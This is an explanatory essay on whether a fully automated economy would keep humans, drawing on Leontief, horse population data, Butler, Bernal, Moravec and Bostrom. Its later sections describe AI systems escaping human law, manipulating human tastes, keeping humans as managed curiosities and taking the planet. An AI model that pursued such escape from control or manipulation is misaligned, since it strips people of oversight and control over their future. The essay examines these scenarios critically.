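# Would a purely competitive economy keep humans only as a curiosity, and would a replacement humans prefer be a loss?

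## The worry, its premises and the example of the working horse

Economists have argued for two centuries over what becomes of people whose work a machine can do more cheaply. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Wassily Leontief, 1979) traces the dispute to the Luddites, textile workers who wrecked new knitting machines in Nottingham around 1811. Economists sided with the mill owners and held that technological unemployment was an illusion. John Stuart Mill at first agreed that displaced workers would find equally good jobs elsewhere, but later admitted that more and better machines could lower total demand for labour.

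That debate is about jobs. A more drastic version asks whether an economy with no need of human work would have any place for humans, or for the beauty, play and company that humans care about. Set out as an argument, the worry has four premises:

1. Machines come to do all productive work more cheaply than people can.
2. Agents that spend on anything that does not raise output lose ground to agents that do not. (An agent here is whatever owns and spends: a person, a firm, a fund, perhaps a machine acting on its own account.)
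3. The human share of purchasing power therefore falls towards nothing, and the weight of human taste falls with it.
4. Whatever keeps humans in existence after that is a minor interest of someone else's.

If all four hold, humans survive as a curiosity or do not survive.

A second question, which arises even without competition or poverty, is whether it would be a loss if people preferred their replacements. Suppose people keep their money and freely choose machines over humans at each step, first for songs, then for company, and finally as heirs. In this case, called preferred replacement, everybody gets what they chose. Whether something valuable has still been lost is a question about value, which facts about wages can't settle. Accepting or rejecting the premises above doesn't commit a person to thinking preferred replacement is good or bad.

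### What a market passes on

Markets are compatible with beauty. A steel mill buys ore because a carmaker buys steel, and the carmaker buys steel because some family wants a car. The family's purchase is end demand, meaning a purchase made for its own sake rather than to produce something else for sale. All the orders further up the chain depend on it. If the family would rather have a painted ceiling, the money goes to plasterers and painters, and the market works just as well.

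Philosophers say that the ore has instrumental value because it is valuable for what it brings about, while the painted ceiling has final value because it is valuable for its own sake. Aesthetic value is the kind of final value a thing has as an object of appreciation. A thing can have both instrumental and final value. For example, a farmer in 1910 might have valued his mare for pulling the plough and also been fond of her.

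Wants affect a market only when they are backed by money. Purchasing power is the share of wealth and income that gives an agent's wants this effect, and a person who has none can want painted ceilings without changing any prices. So beauty disappears from the economy only if the agents who want it run out of money. Someone who accepts only that machines will do all the work should expect a very rich society with many painted ceilings. The worry also depends on the claims about losing ground and about the shrinking human share.

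In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe one way people could lose ground. Ben Thompson quotes and disputes the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. Trammell and Patel argue that capital and labour complemented each other in the past. An extra hammer was worth little without a worker to swing it, so adding hammers made workers more valuable. When the rich saved heavily, the return on capital therefore fell and wages rose, so inequality caused by saving alone corrected itself. If machines replace workers, they argue, this correction disappears. Almost everything then ends up with those who were richest when the transition happened, or their heirs, and within that group with those who save most and invest for the longest run.

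Suppose two estates of equal size each earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends two-fifths of its return on music, gardens and dinners, and so grows at 3 per cent. After a century, the first estate is nearly seven times the size of the second. The second estate's share of their joint wealth has fallen from a half to about 13 per cent, and after two centuries it is about 2 per cent. But the second estate is hardly poor, since it grows nineteenfold in the first century.

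Whether a falling share of wealth harms its owner depends on what the owner needs to buy. Nineteen times the wealth buys much more of anything whose supply can grow, such as cloth or recorded music. But when supply is fixed, as with land, the richest bidders set the price, and an owner with 2 per cent of the wealth can expect to get about 2 per cent of the land.

Trammell and Patel's argument also falls short of the worry, because their winners are still people, and a family that has saved for two hundred years may decide to spend its money on a cathedral. Human taste disappears only if the winners never spend on anything for its own sake, or have tastes unlike ours. That would take something closer to the selection described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the agents that gain resources and copy themselves fastest come to fill the population. Trammell and Patel also think a steep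 global tax on capital would check the drift, though they see little else that would.

### The wage ceiling

Suppose a machine does a day's work for $5, and a person's food, housing and other upkeep cost $20 a day. No employer has a reason to pay the person more than $5 for the same result. This limit is the wage ceiling, the most an employer will pay a person for a task given the price of having a machine do it. Even a person who works well every day of the year at that wage will be $15 a day short of the cost of their upkeep.

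The missing $15 can come from property, from transfers (a state pension, a relative, charity), or from buyers who will pay above the ceiling for a human in particular. Covering it from property takes $5,475 a year, which requires about $110,000 of capital at a return of 5 per cent. If the machine's price falls from $5 to $1, the gap widens only to $19 and the capital required rises to about $139,000. Most of the damage comes when the ceiling drops below upkeep. After that, the distribution of property affects the worker's position much more than further improvement in the machines does.

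Leontief considered whether people could keep their jobs by accepting lower wages. He thought that in many operations even very cheap labour could not compete with powerful machines. He also thought a drastic general wage cut would delay the adoption of labour-saving technology for a while, but the old trend would return unless the government also put up barriers. In the example, a worker who offers to do the job for $4.90 keeps it until the machine costs $4.80.

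However, both numbers in the example can move in the worker's favour. The $5 is a market price. If machines are scarce relative to the work to be done, employers bid that price up, the ceiling rises with it, and people keep the jobs in which the machines' advantage is smallest, even if machines are better at all of them. The ceiling stays low only if builders can keep making more machines at a roughly constant cost.

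Upkeep can fall too, since machines that lower wages also lower the price of bread. Thompson relies on this when he argues that if robots can do every job, they can do every job for everyone, and it is unclear why it should matter who owns them. If upkeep fell to $4, a wage of $5 would be enough to live on. The difficulty is that upkeep includes land. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib (2011) that he and his fellow economist Robin Hanson nearly agreed that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike. One reader replied that this would be the robot's subsistence, which is probably lower than a human's. Another pointed out that land rents would rise so far that anyone without land would have trouble paying for a place to live. These are blog comments, but they raise an objection that optimists have to answer, which is that cheap goods help workers only if space and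 energy get cheap as well.

A different reply is that demand might keep people in work. Brynjolfsson (2017), in lecture slides listing reasons why labour might keep its place, quotes Alfred Marshall on the countless variety of human wants. He also quotes James Bessen of Boston University on the fact that the United States had more bank tellers, sales clerks, receptionists and secretaries in 2009 than in 1999. Bessen attributed this to demand, an explanation that works as long as a person remains the cheapest or only means of doing some part of the job. Endless wants guarantee endless work, but not that people will do it.

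### What happened to the horse

Horses have already faced this kind of competition from machines. A working horse's upkeep was feed, stabling and care, and the ceiling on the value of its work was the cost of doing the same ploughing or hauling with an engine. For a long time the ceiling stayed well above the upkeep. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that the number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express. An observer in 1900 could have wrongly concluded from this record that new technology always creates more work for horses.

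*The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives the series up to 1960. The later figures are estimates from the American Horse Council, the industry's lobbying organisation, most recently in its *2023 Economic Impact Study*.

| Year | US animals (millions) | Coverage and source |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 | Horses and mules, Kilby |
| 1915 | 26.5 | Horses and mules, Kilby |
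| 1920 | 25.2 | Horses and mules, Kilby |
| 1940 | 13.9 | Horses and mules, Kilby |
| 1960 | 3.1 | Horses and mules, Kilby |
| 2003 | 9.2 | Horses only, industry estimate in Kilby |
| 2023 | 6.65 | Horses only, American Horse Council |

In *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a survey for the US Department of Agriculture, Csorba (1959) explained that farmers replaced their animals because a tractor got more done in less time. The survey also cited a 1943 study in the South in which tractors cut the operating expense per acre of some tasks by up to half compared with mules. Animals remained in use longest on small cotton and tobacco farms whose owners could not afford a tractor and its implements. About two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules for field work in 1956 used them on fewer than ten days that year.

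A horse can live for twenty-five years or more, so a decline spread over four decades could have happened largely because owners did not breed replacements. Slaughter played a larger part in the later stages. Between 1948 and 1958, by Csorba's figures, federally inspected plants slaughtered a number of horses and mules equal to about 40 per cent of the drop in farm numbers, mostly for dog and cat food. In 1940 the figure was 6 per cent. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) explains that, at the margin, the horse was no longer worth its feed and care.

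Then the numbers recovered, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with work. According to the American Horse Council's 2023 figures, racing adds $16 billion a year in direct value to the American economy, competition $15.6 billion and recreation $14.5 billion, while traditional working horses add $2.6 billion. Even the last category overstates how much horses still work. In the Council's *A deeper dive into the AHC Foundation's 2017 Economic Impact Study* (2018), working horses made up 8 per cent of the horse population. They included police horses, carriage horses, therapy animals and horses for riding lessons, so a fair part of their work consists of being around people who like horses.

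Today's totals are uncertain. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* found only 2.4 million horses and ponies and 258,000 mules, burros and donkeys, but it covered only farms and so missed most riding stables and back paddocks. Kilby warns that the Horse Council gathers its data mainly for political purposes and has an interest in large numbers. She still judged its 2003 estimate the most complete available, because two independent surveys of different kinds of owner, added together, came to nearly the same total. Today's true total is probably closer to the larger figure.

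The security of an animal kept for pleasure depends on people's income and on fashion, which matters for the worry about humans. According to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024), Thoroughbred breeders registered about 2,000 foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 by the late 1980s, while the number of working horses collapsed. By 2022 Thoroughbred registrations had fallen to about 17,300. Registrations across the main American breeds fell by 55 per cent between 2001 and 2022, and the Foundation links this fall to the recession that began in 2007.

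Horses without owners are more tightly controlled. The federal Bureau of Land Management sets an upper limit for each wild herd according to the resources of the range. When Kilby wrote, the target for horses and burros together was 28,000 animals, but some 32,000 were on the range and another 26,000 were in holding facilities. The Bureau removed surplus animals, offered them for adoption and used contraception to slow breeding. A 2004 change in the law also allowed it to sell, without conditions, animals that nobody adopted. About half of the programme's $39.6 million budget was spent on keeping captured animals. These horses are a fairly exact example of living as someone else's minor interest, since a statute protects them and their keepers limit their number.

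The horse's history supports the first and last steps of the argument, but not the steps between. Horses came back because human riders had money and spent it on something that raised nobody's output, and no thriftier class of non-riders has driven those riders out of the economy. A third of the horse owners in the Foundation's survey had household incomes of $150,000 or more, compared with 19 per cent of all US households. Seventy years is a short time for differences in saving to show, though, and most riders presumably still earn wages.

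### Workers, horses and the vote

Leontief made the comparison between horses and workers famous. He wrote in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that the importance of human beings in production would shrink as that of horses had in farming before tractors replaced them altogether. In a 1982 passage, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints in *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he addressed the obvious objection that people displaced from muscle work had moved on to mental work, which horses could not do. He argued that machines were now taking over the functions of the nervous system, first in simple mental tasks and then in harder ones, so displaced workers were losing that alternative.

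He also noticed how misleading the usual productivity statistics would be while this went on. If the harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, output per horse rises every year until there are none. Similarly, a million long-distance calls once took several thousand telephone operators, later several hundred, then a few dozen, and output per operator would become infinite once no operators were left. Rising output per worker is therefore weak evidence that workers are safe.

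But Leontief did not think that people would share the horse's fate. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979; they can reason, and in a democracy they can vote. The newspaper column *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes his remark elsewhere that horses with a vote might have got the money they needed from Congress. He proposed shorter working hours combined with income support. The American working week in manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s but was still 41.8 in 1977, and he no longer expected the market alone to shorten it further. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that humans, unlike horses, can revolt.

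Votes matter to the argument because people can vote for transfers, which give them purchasing power. A state that taxes the owners of machines and pays its citizens an income directly halts the fall in the human share, whatever the wage ceiling is. This requires a state that can tax those owners and still answers to voters whose work it no longer needs. Leontief, writing about Social Security and unemployment benefit, assumed both.

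The second difference is property, and Caplan's optimism depends on it. Biological humans would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, and would live on the income from them while the robots got by on their wages. This is a good answer for owners, but it doesn't cover people without property once they too are not worth their upkeep at the margin. The Equitable Growth post raises this problem. Thompson finds it odd to imagine that such capable machines would still obey human owners under the property law of 2025. He means this as an objection to Trammell and Patel's fear of inequality, but it weakens Caplan's case at least as much, because property rights protect owners only while somebody enforces them.

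Finally, people are customers as well as workers. A horse's oats were only a cost to the farmer, but the bread a worker buys is also income for a baker. Thompson expects human buyers to keep paying for human performers, partners and artists because they are human, which would sustain an economy of human labour however good the machines become. If he is right about this preference, people could earn a living from one another by singing, cooking and teaching, and the wage ceiling would not matter for trade among themselves. But they would still have to buy land, energy and materials from outside the group, competing with bidders who don't want their services, and they could pay only with what they already owned or what a government gave them.

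## Bernal's human zoo, Moravec's retirement and the hope that a curious machine would keep us

People who produce nothing others want, own nothing and get no income from a government survive only if somebody has a reason to keep them. Since the 1860s, writers have suggested that humans might stay useful, that the law might require machines to support them, or that a superior mind might find them interesting.

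### Domestic animals

The novelist Samuel Butler thought machines would keep people because people would be useful to them. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter to the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that people were already building the creature that would succeed them as ruler of the earth. Man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off tame than wild. Butler reasoned that owners mostly treat their animals kindly and that machines would have a strong motive to do the same. They could not eat people, and they would need people to build, feed and repair machines and to break up the dead ones for parts.

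In this picture, machines are kind to humans because they need them. Butler saw that this need might end once machines could reproduce. He added that people had every interest in helping them do so, and that machines already helped to make other machines.

He returned to the idea in *The Machines*, an imaginary treatise against machinery in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The treatise's writer despises people who see no cause for anxiety so long as man is "in any way profitable to the machines". These people also expect most others to accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price, especially if it arrives too slowly to hurt anyone's pride. The writer responds with more horror than argument. He says he can't bear the thought of being superseded, just as he can't bear the thought that his ancestors were not human. The comparison is awkward because Darwin had already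 argued that humans have such ancestors. The Erewhonians side with the writer and destroy their machines.

A second Erewhonian objects that machines are only detachable human limbs, so no rival race exists. He calls a train a foot that five hundred people may own at once. But he also says that only millionaires have the full set of limbs, so everyone else still faces the problem of who owns the machines.

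Butler's condition is that humans remain profitable. Once machines can build, feed and repair one another, humans no longer meet it, just as working horses didn't after the tractor. The comparison with livestock then gives no comfort, because farmers keep large numbers of cattle and sheep for what the animals produce.

### The zoo that science builds

In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, described humans kept by others who have no use for their work. He assumed that society would manage to feed and house everyone, whether through organised capitalism or Soviet planning. Intelligence had evolved to satisfy hunger and desire, and once these were satisfied, some people might "live to think instead of thinking to live". He expected only some to do so because evolution, as with the fish that mostly stayed in the sea, seldom moves a whole population into a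 new way of life.

Earlier elites had never split off permanently. They differed from other people only on the surface and did not keep advancing, so they fell or the majority caught up. Bernal thought scientists would be different in both respects. They would run the world as an efficient "food and comfort machine" while continuing research that would let them replace parts of their bodies and settle in space. He guessed that they and the experts who thought like them would make up about a tenth of the population. The rest would enjoy their bodies, practise the arts, support their religions and leave the machinery to others. Psychology would let the rulers keep them in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". If the majority ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to act.

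Bernal took two obstacles seriously. Science needed more and more routine workers and had to recruit talent from every class, which tied it to the rest of society. Scientists also felt part of humanity and would have been shocked by the suggestion that they were abandoning it. He expected both obstacles to weaken. Research institutions would acquire large funds of their own, probably under a future Soviet state, since a capitalist one would be unlikely to let them grow so rich. Their members would then identify with the progress of science more than with any class or nation, and Bernal wrote that "their curiosity and its effects may be stronger than their humanity".

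In the previous chapter of his book, Bernal expected machinery to serve discovery instead of production, and the need for consumer goods to shrink as the altered humans shed their bodies. He also expected beauty to survive. Much of the sexual drive would go into aesthetic creation, and deciding on a desirable form for the universe would be "nothing more nor less than art". Humans could therefore end up as a curiosity in a civilisation devoted to art and research, without the competition that the first three premises of the worry describe.

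Bernal thought the fate of the old humanity would depend on how much room there was. If both kinds had to share one planet, the better organised would reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the altered humans had already moved into space, they could leave Earth to the old kind and regard them with "a curious reverence". Earth might become a "human zoo", run so intelligently that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment.

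Bernal gave his whole scheme "about an even chance", including mechanised bodies, space colonies and one or more new species. The human zoo is only one of the endings he considered, so its chance must be lower. His estimate also relies on a trend towards rule by scientific experts, which has gone much less far than he expected. Governments and companies still employ most scientists and set their budgets.

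Bernal thought the zoo should please both sides, because scientists would gain knowledge and humanists would get the good life on earth. But the humanists would get it only if a life can be good when the person living it is deceived about its purpose. Keepers who experiment must also sometimes change their subjects' conditions, and subjects who don't know about the experiment can't refuse. Bernal admitted that the prospect somehow fails to satisfy. He attributed this to a wish for the future to be mysterious, but the reason may be that people dislike being managed.

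### Outbid, then pensioned

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, expected market competition to displace humans. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes the central passage from Moravec's book *Robot*. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north, with only slight advantages, displaced almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that robots in a completely free market would do the same to humans without intending it. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space, and would drive the price of all three "beyond human reach".

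The wage ceiling limits what people can earn, and this process also raises the prices they have to pay. Suppose a hectare of wheat brings in $1,000 a year after costs, while solar panels on the same hectare would power machines that earn $50,000. The landowner will rent the field to the panel company unless the return on wheat rises fiftyfold. Better farm robots would barely lower the price of wheat, because most of its cost would be the land. The landowner profits from this, but someone living on a fixed pension may be unable to buy bread.

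In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) also explained why people could not all live by entertaining one another while robots ran farming and manufacturing. Today, some of the money that service workers earn comes from customers who work in those industries, but efficient robots would not spend money on entertainment. Money would collect in the robot industries and grow scarce everywhere else. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with essential goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still have dividends to spend, so other people could live by serving them, as tradesmen once served the gentry. Moravec doubted that a democratic majority would tolerate this arrangement when it could vote to change it.

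Moravec's remedy was to tax automated companies. He mentioned a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. For the United States, he suggested extending Social Security by paying out the tax revenue as pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

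Under this plan, human taste would govern the economy again. Companies would earn most of their income from human customers, so they would compete to invent things people like, such as robotic playmates and works of art made for a single person. Taxes on the companies would fund citizens' pensions, which citizens would spend on the companies' products. The companies would get their money back, but nothing else in exchange for their goods. A company that could avoid the tax and keep its steel and electricity for its own growth would do better, so commercial interest alone would not sustain the retirement.

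Moravec's scheme depends on law. Only humans would vote, and designers would build company law into the machines' motives, including human rights and limits on monopoly, so that the companies had no desire to cheat. Law-abiding companies would act together against any that went wrong. Moravec still expected problems on Earth, where companies would leave communities that taxed them too heavily. They would also study human psychology closely enough to steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers", and so shape the tastes that were supposed to govern them. The journalist Charles Platt, who profiled Moravec for Wired in 1995 (*Superhumanism*), told him that the system looked unstable. Moravec agreed, and said that writing those laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

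### Beyond the reach of the tax

Moravec thought the arrangement would break down in space, partly because companies would be competing for human customers. To keep inventing new products, they would need enormous research facilities. These would be dangerous, so Earth's governments would tax them heavily. Space would offer plentiful sunlight and minerals, with no neighbours to harm. A company could send a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where robots would use local material to build a research station and then send designs home.

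While the parent company survives, it controls the station and is itself subject to human law. If the company goes bankrupt, the station keeps working with no owner, no customers and no tax authority nearby. Platt quotes Moravec as calling the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

The built-in laws come to have little effect on these machines because, far from people, they rarely meet a situation to which the laws apply. The machines also redesign themselves, and no voters are there to insist that each new design keep the old rules. Moravec called them "Exes", a word he also used for former humans who had given up their legal status, pension and vote on Earth so that they could rebuild themselves freely elsewhere. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be "eaten", meaning that others would take over its space, materials and energy. The completely free market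 would return in a place where nobody supported pensioners, and it would develop faster than the economy on Earth.

Moravec gave conflicting accounts of how this would end. In 1993 he suggested that companies might jointly defend the planet, and he expected many Exes to stay decent because trustworthy ones would find more partners. Two years later he told Platt that machines in space would eventually want the planet. He said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions", although he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

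The argument from reputation is too weak to protect humans. Reputation gives an Ex a reason to keep its word to those it expects to trade with, but no reason to spare people who have nothing to offer. The argument about bankruptcy is better, because it requires no rebellion and no mistake in the original laws. States could respond by banning such stations or by requiring a device that shuts them down when the parent company fails. But every state would have to enforce the rule, and any state that ignored it could offer its companies cheap energy and freedom from tax.

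### Would a curious machine keep humans?

In an earlier essay, *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined humans trying to earn a living among such minds. The humans had copied their own minds into computers and had to buy memory and computing time in a free market. He estimated that a human mind takes up less than 10^15 bits, but that a simulated body and surroundings to keep it sane raise the total to about 10^18, so a human would pay roughly a thousand times as much for storage as the mind alone requires. A few people might find a niche making "human-flavored art". Others would feel pressure to drop the simulated body, and then to replace their inner thought processes with more efficient ones, until nothing human was left.

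Moravec's last hope for humanity was that the machines would be curious about their origins. He told Platt that they would care about humans for the same reason that humans care about how life began. With enough computing power, they could trace events backwards and rebuild human civilisation as a simulation, using very little of their resources. This would require much more information about the past than seems likely to survive. Even if it worked, it would only resurrect people after everyone had died, and would not protect the living.

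When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed building a maximally curious AI that would try to understand the universe. He argued that it would spare humanity because a universe with humans is more interesting than one without them.

Musk is probably right that people are more interesting than bare rock, but the machine would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in a reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), that scientists are curious about fruit flies and that the flies rarely benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue more broadly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that whatever a machine ends up wanting, happy and free people are unlikely to be the most efficient means of getting it.

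A machine that kept humans out of curiosity might not need many of them. A pollster who questions 1,000 randomly chosen people can usually estimate a whole nation's opinion to within about three percentage points, and would need to question four times as many to halve that error. The machine would likewise learn a great deal from the first thousand humans it studied and very little from the eight-billionth.

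Curiosity could favour freedom. A zoologist who wants to know how wolves live leaves them in the wild, and a machine interested in undisturbed human behaviour might leave people alone, or let them believe they were free, as in Bernal's zoo. But a machine that wanted to know how people behave in a famine would have a reason to cause one. A curious machine would also have little reason to leave human nature unchanged. Geneticists have bred thousands of strains of fruit fly because the differences are informative. If good records or simulations could answer its remaining questions, the machine could consult those and use the planet for something else.

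A defender of Musk's idea could reply that people keep producing new music, jokes, religions and theorems, and that billions of free people produce more of them than a thousand captives would. This would be a good reason to keep a large and free population, provided the machine could not produce equally interesting things itself with fewer resources. Moravec's own attitude suggests that the machine's interest might also fade. He liked people and expected machines to like them, yet he asked Platt whether anyone really wanted millennia more of "the same old human soap opera". He thought people had already played out most of the interesting situations, and a much faster mind might reach that view sooner.

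### What keeping humans would cost

The best reply to these objections is that keeping humans might take so few resources that even a faint concern for them would be enough. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a machine civilisation that had spread through the solar system could leave the planet alone and give up almost nothing. Simulated people would need even less. On Moravec's estimates of how much data the solar system's atoms could store, eight billion people and their surroundings would fill less than one part in 10^26 of that capacity.

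This reply also weakens the premise that agents lose ground when they spend on anything unproductive, since a small enough expense would hardly set them back. If two estates of equal size each earned 5 per cent a year, and one gave up one part in two billion of its return to keep Earth sunlit, it would take nearly thirty billion years, about twice the present age of the universe, to fall to half the size of the other.

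The calculation assumes that the machines have already spread beyond Earth. While they are still confined to it, the land and energy that people use are a large share of what is available, so sparing them means giving up a lot. The calculation also assumes that the whole civilisation shares the loss. That may be true if one agent controls the solar system or many agents have a binding agreement. Among Moravec's competing Exes, the loss would fall on whichever of them were close enough to use the planet. Those few could be giving up a large part of what they might gain, and a neighbour without scruples could take the planet first.

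The low cost of keeping humans also matters only if the machines have some concern for them. Platt reports that Moravec expected such concern because machines would grow out of human programming as children grow from their parents' DNA, and so would keep many human priorities. But Moravec also expected the Exes to rewrite themselves repeatedly. Humans have a mixed record with other species. Americans pay taxes to keep wild horses that do no work, but people have also wiped out many species that biologists would have loved to study, usually because people wanted the land.

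To keep humans, the machine would also have to care about living people. A machine whose only goal is information about humans can store that information and use the planet for something else, even if sparing the planet would have taken very few resources.

### What "preserved" could mean

The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), an article on Moravec's book, predicts unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure for humans, but adds that they may have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve. Both can be true of the same people, because "preserved" can refer to their number, their freedom, how much they can consume, or whether they have any control over the future. The futures these writers describe differ on all four.

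| Future | Number | Freedom | Wealth | Control over the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic animals (*The Machines*) | As many as the machines can use | None; the machines rule "with a rod of iron" | Better food and clothing than before | None |
| Human zoo (Bernal) | Perhaps nine-tenths of humanity at first; the keepers could reduce it | Apparent only | Plenty | None |
| Retirement on a tax (Moravec) | Everyone | Wide, but nobody may both stay on Earth and become a machine | Very high | Votes on tax and company law, while the law holds |
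| Replay in a simulation (Moravec) | Any number of copies, after the originals have died | Whatever the simulating mind allows | Whatever the simulation contains | None |

When the budget is fixed, supporting more people leaves less for each. A keeper who promises every person a comfortable life therefore has a reason to limit births, as the Bureau of Land Management does with its herds. People can also lose their freedom while staying wealthy, and the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo would not notice that they had lost it.

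Control is especially important because people who have it can recover the other three. Moravec's pensioners could vote for a larger pension or repeal a rule they disliked, while the people in Bernal's zoo would depend on their keepers continuing to think them worth keeping. The argument that machines could provide for humans with few resources is also weakest for control. Leaving Earth in sunlight would take about one part in two billion of a machine civilisation's energy, but letting humans decide what happens to the rest of the solar system could mean giving up everything else it wanted to do there.

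## Bostrom's two futures in which competition removes what people value

Moravec expected copied human minds to shed their human parts as they competed for memory and computing time. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) extended a similar picture to evolution in general. He thought the past emergence of consciousness, language and science was poor evidence for the common belief that evolution will keep producing things worth having. If life died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it began, everyone able to consider the evidence would live on one of the remaining planets and see an unbroken history of progress.

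Even a reliable trend can reverse, and Bostrom described two futures in which this happens. In both, technology improves and society grows more complex without any collapse, but competition removes everything people care about. He saw no strong reason to believe or deny that events lead to such futures by default, and he wanted readers to be less confident that they don't.

### Minds that buy in their abilities

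Both futures are easiest to picture with emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would. An emulation could copy itself almost instantly. With better neuroscience, engineers could also isolate single abilities, such as arithmetic, as modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that followed a common standard would work with more partners and earn more, so minds would face pressure to standardise. Emulations would then begin to buy abilities instead of keeping their own. They might start with accounting, then pay modules to put their thoughts into words, and finally hire others to scan their goals and run their personal lives.

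Some emulations would rather do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them with hobbyists who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. Someone who spends forty hours knitting a cardigan that a shop sells for $50 earns at most $1.25 an hour, which she can afford because a salary or a pension pays her rent. But suppose an emulation earns just enough to pay for the computer it runs on. If it spends ten hours on accounts that a specialised module would do for the price of one hour's work, it loses nine hours' income and can't pay for its hardware. An emulation with some savings would survive, but it would make fewer copies than its rivals. In time, nearly the whole population would descend from emulations that bought the module.

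The economy might eventually consist of modules trading with one another, and Bostrom doubts that it would contain any conscious beings. Companies and states are more complex than a person, yet most people value them only for what they do for the people in them. Most people also see nothing wrong with deleting code, or with a surgeon removing a small diseased part of a brain. A society could therefore contain both enormous and tiny structures without anyone in it being conscious. Bostrom called this "an uninhabited society". Ten years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, he compared it to "a Disneyland with no children", in a passage that Scott Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014). Bostrom objects to this world because its machines would feel nothing, not because they would replace biological humans, since he thinks a mind matters equally whether it runs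 on neurons or silicon.

Minds might not split so easily into separate modules. Economists ask a similar question about why companies often employ a lawyer when they could buy legal advice by the hour. Ronald Coase's answer, which Bostrom cites, is that buying takes extra work, such as finding a supplier and explaining the job. Similarly, a mind that needs longer to explain a problem than to solve it will keep the ability to solve it. Bostrom accepts that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind could turn out to be the most efficient, and the economist Robin Hanson expects competitive minds to stay recognisably human. Bostrom replies that the human bundle suits the limits of human brains, which would no longer apply once engineers could copy modules at will and link them at high speed. His reply is a reason to doubt that the human design would stay competitive, but it doesn't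 show that the design would lose.

A mind could also buy all its skills from outside and still be someone. In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values concern. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what they care about. Similarly, an emulation could leave all its work to unconscious modules and spend the income listening to music. It would compete as well as a mind that had given up music, except for the money it spent on listening, so its survival would depend on how much it spent.

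### Work without anything to enjoy

In Bostrom's other future, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. He lists activities that people pursue for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, dancing, philosophy, friendship and sport. People enjoy them because that enjoyment once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a later economy, the fittest worker might be one who does repetitive work without a break to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom calls beings that keep consciousness and these pursuits eudaemonic agents, from the Greek word for a flourishing life.

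Peter McCluskey, in his blog post *Ems Evolve* (2017), is less worried, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work. He suspects that much of the misery of work arises because people evolved to care about shorter time horizons than a career requires, and he would gladly alter his own mind to remove this mismatch. This solves the problem if pleasure is all that matters, but a contented worker who knows nothing of friendship or music would still lack almost everything on Bostrom's list. Employers might also get more work out of unhappy minds. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that competition could make digital workers enjoy their work more or fear underperforming more.

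### Why people can afford their tastes today

A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed. Hardly anyone does, because people inherited a desire for sex and for raising children, and contraception lets them satisfy both without having as many children as possible. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved in an environment different from today's. If technology and society stayed as they are, selection would slowly remove this mismatch, because people who wanted descendants for their own sake, or who disliked birth control, would have more children. Religion could increase family size faster than genetic change could. Women among the Hutterites, a Christian sect that rejects contraception, had an average of nine children each.

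The same disequilibrium helps to explain modern prosperity. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population, as it has for two centuries because people want few children and children take years to grow up. Emulation would remove both limits on population growth. Suppose output doubles every year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, while the number of emulations doubles every month. After one year, 4,096 times as many minds share twice the output, and average income has fallen to about a two-thousandth of its earlier level. Bostrom thought the population could double in days. A state that promised every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall until few could afford another copy and nobody could afford to knit cardigans.

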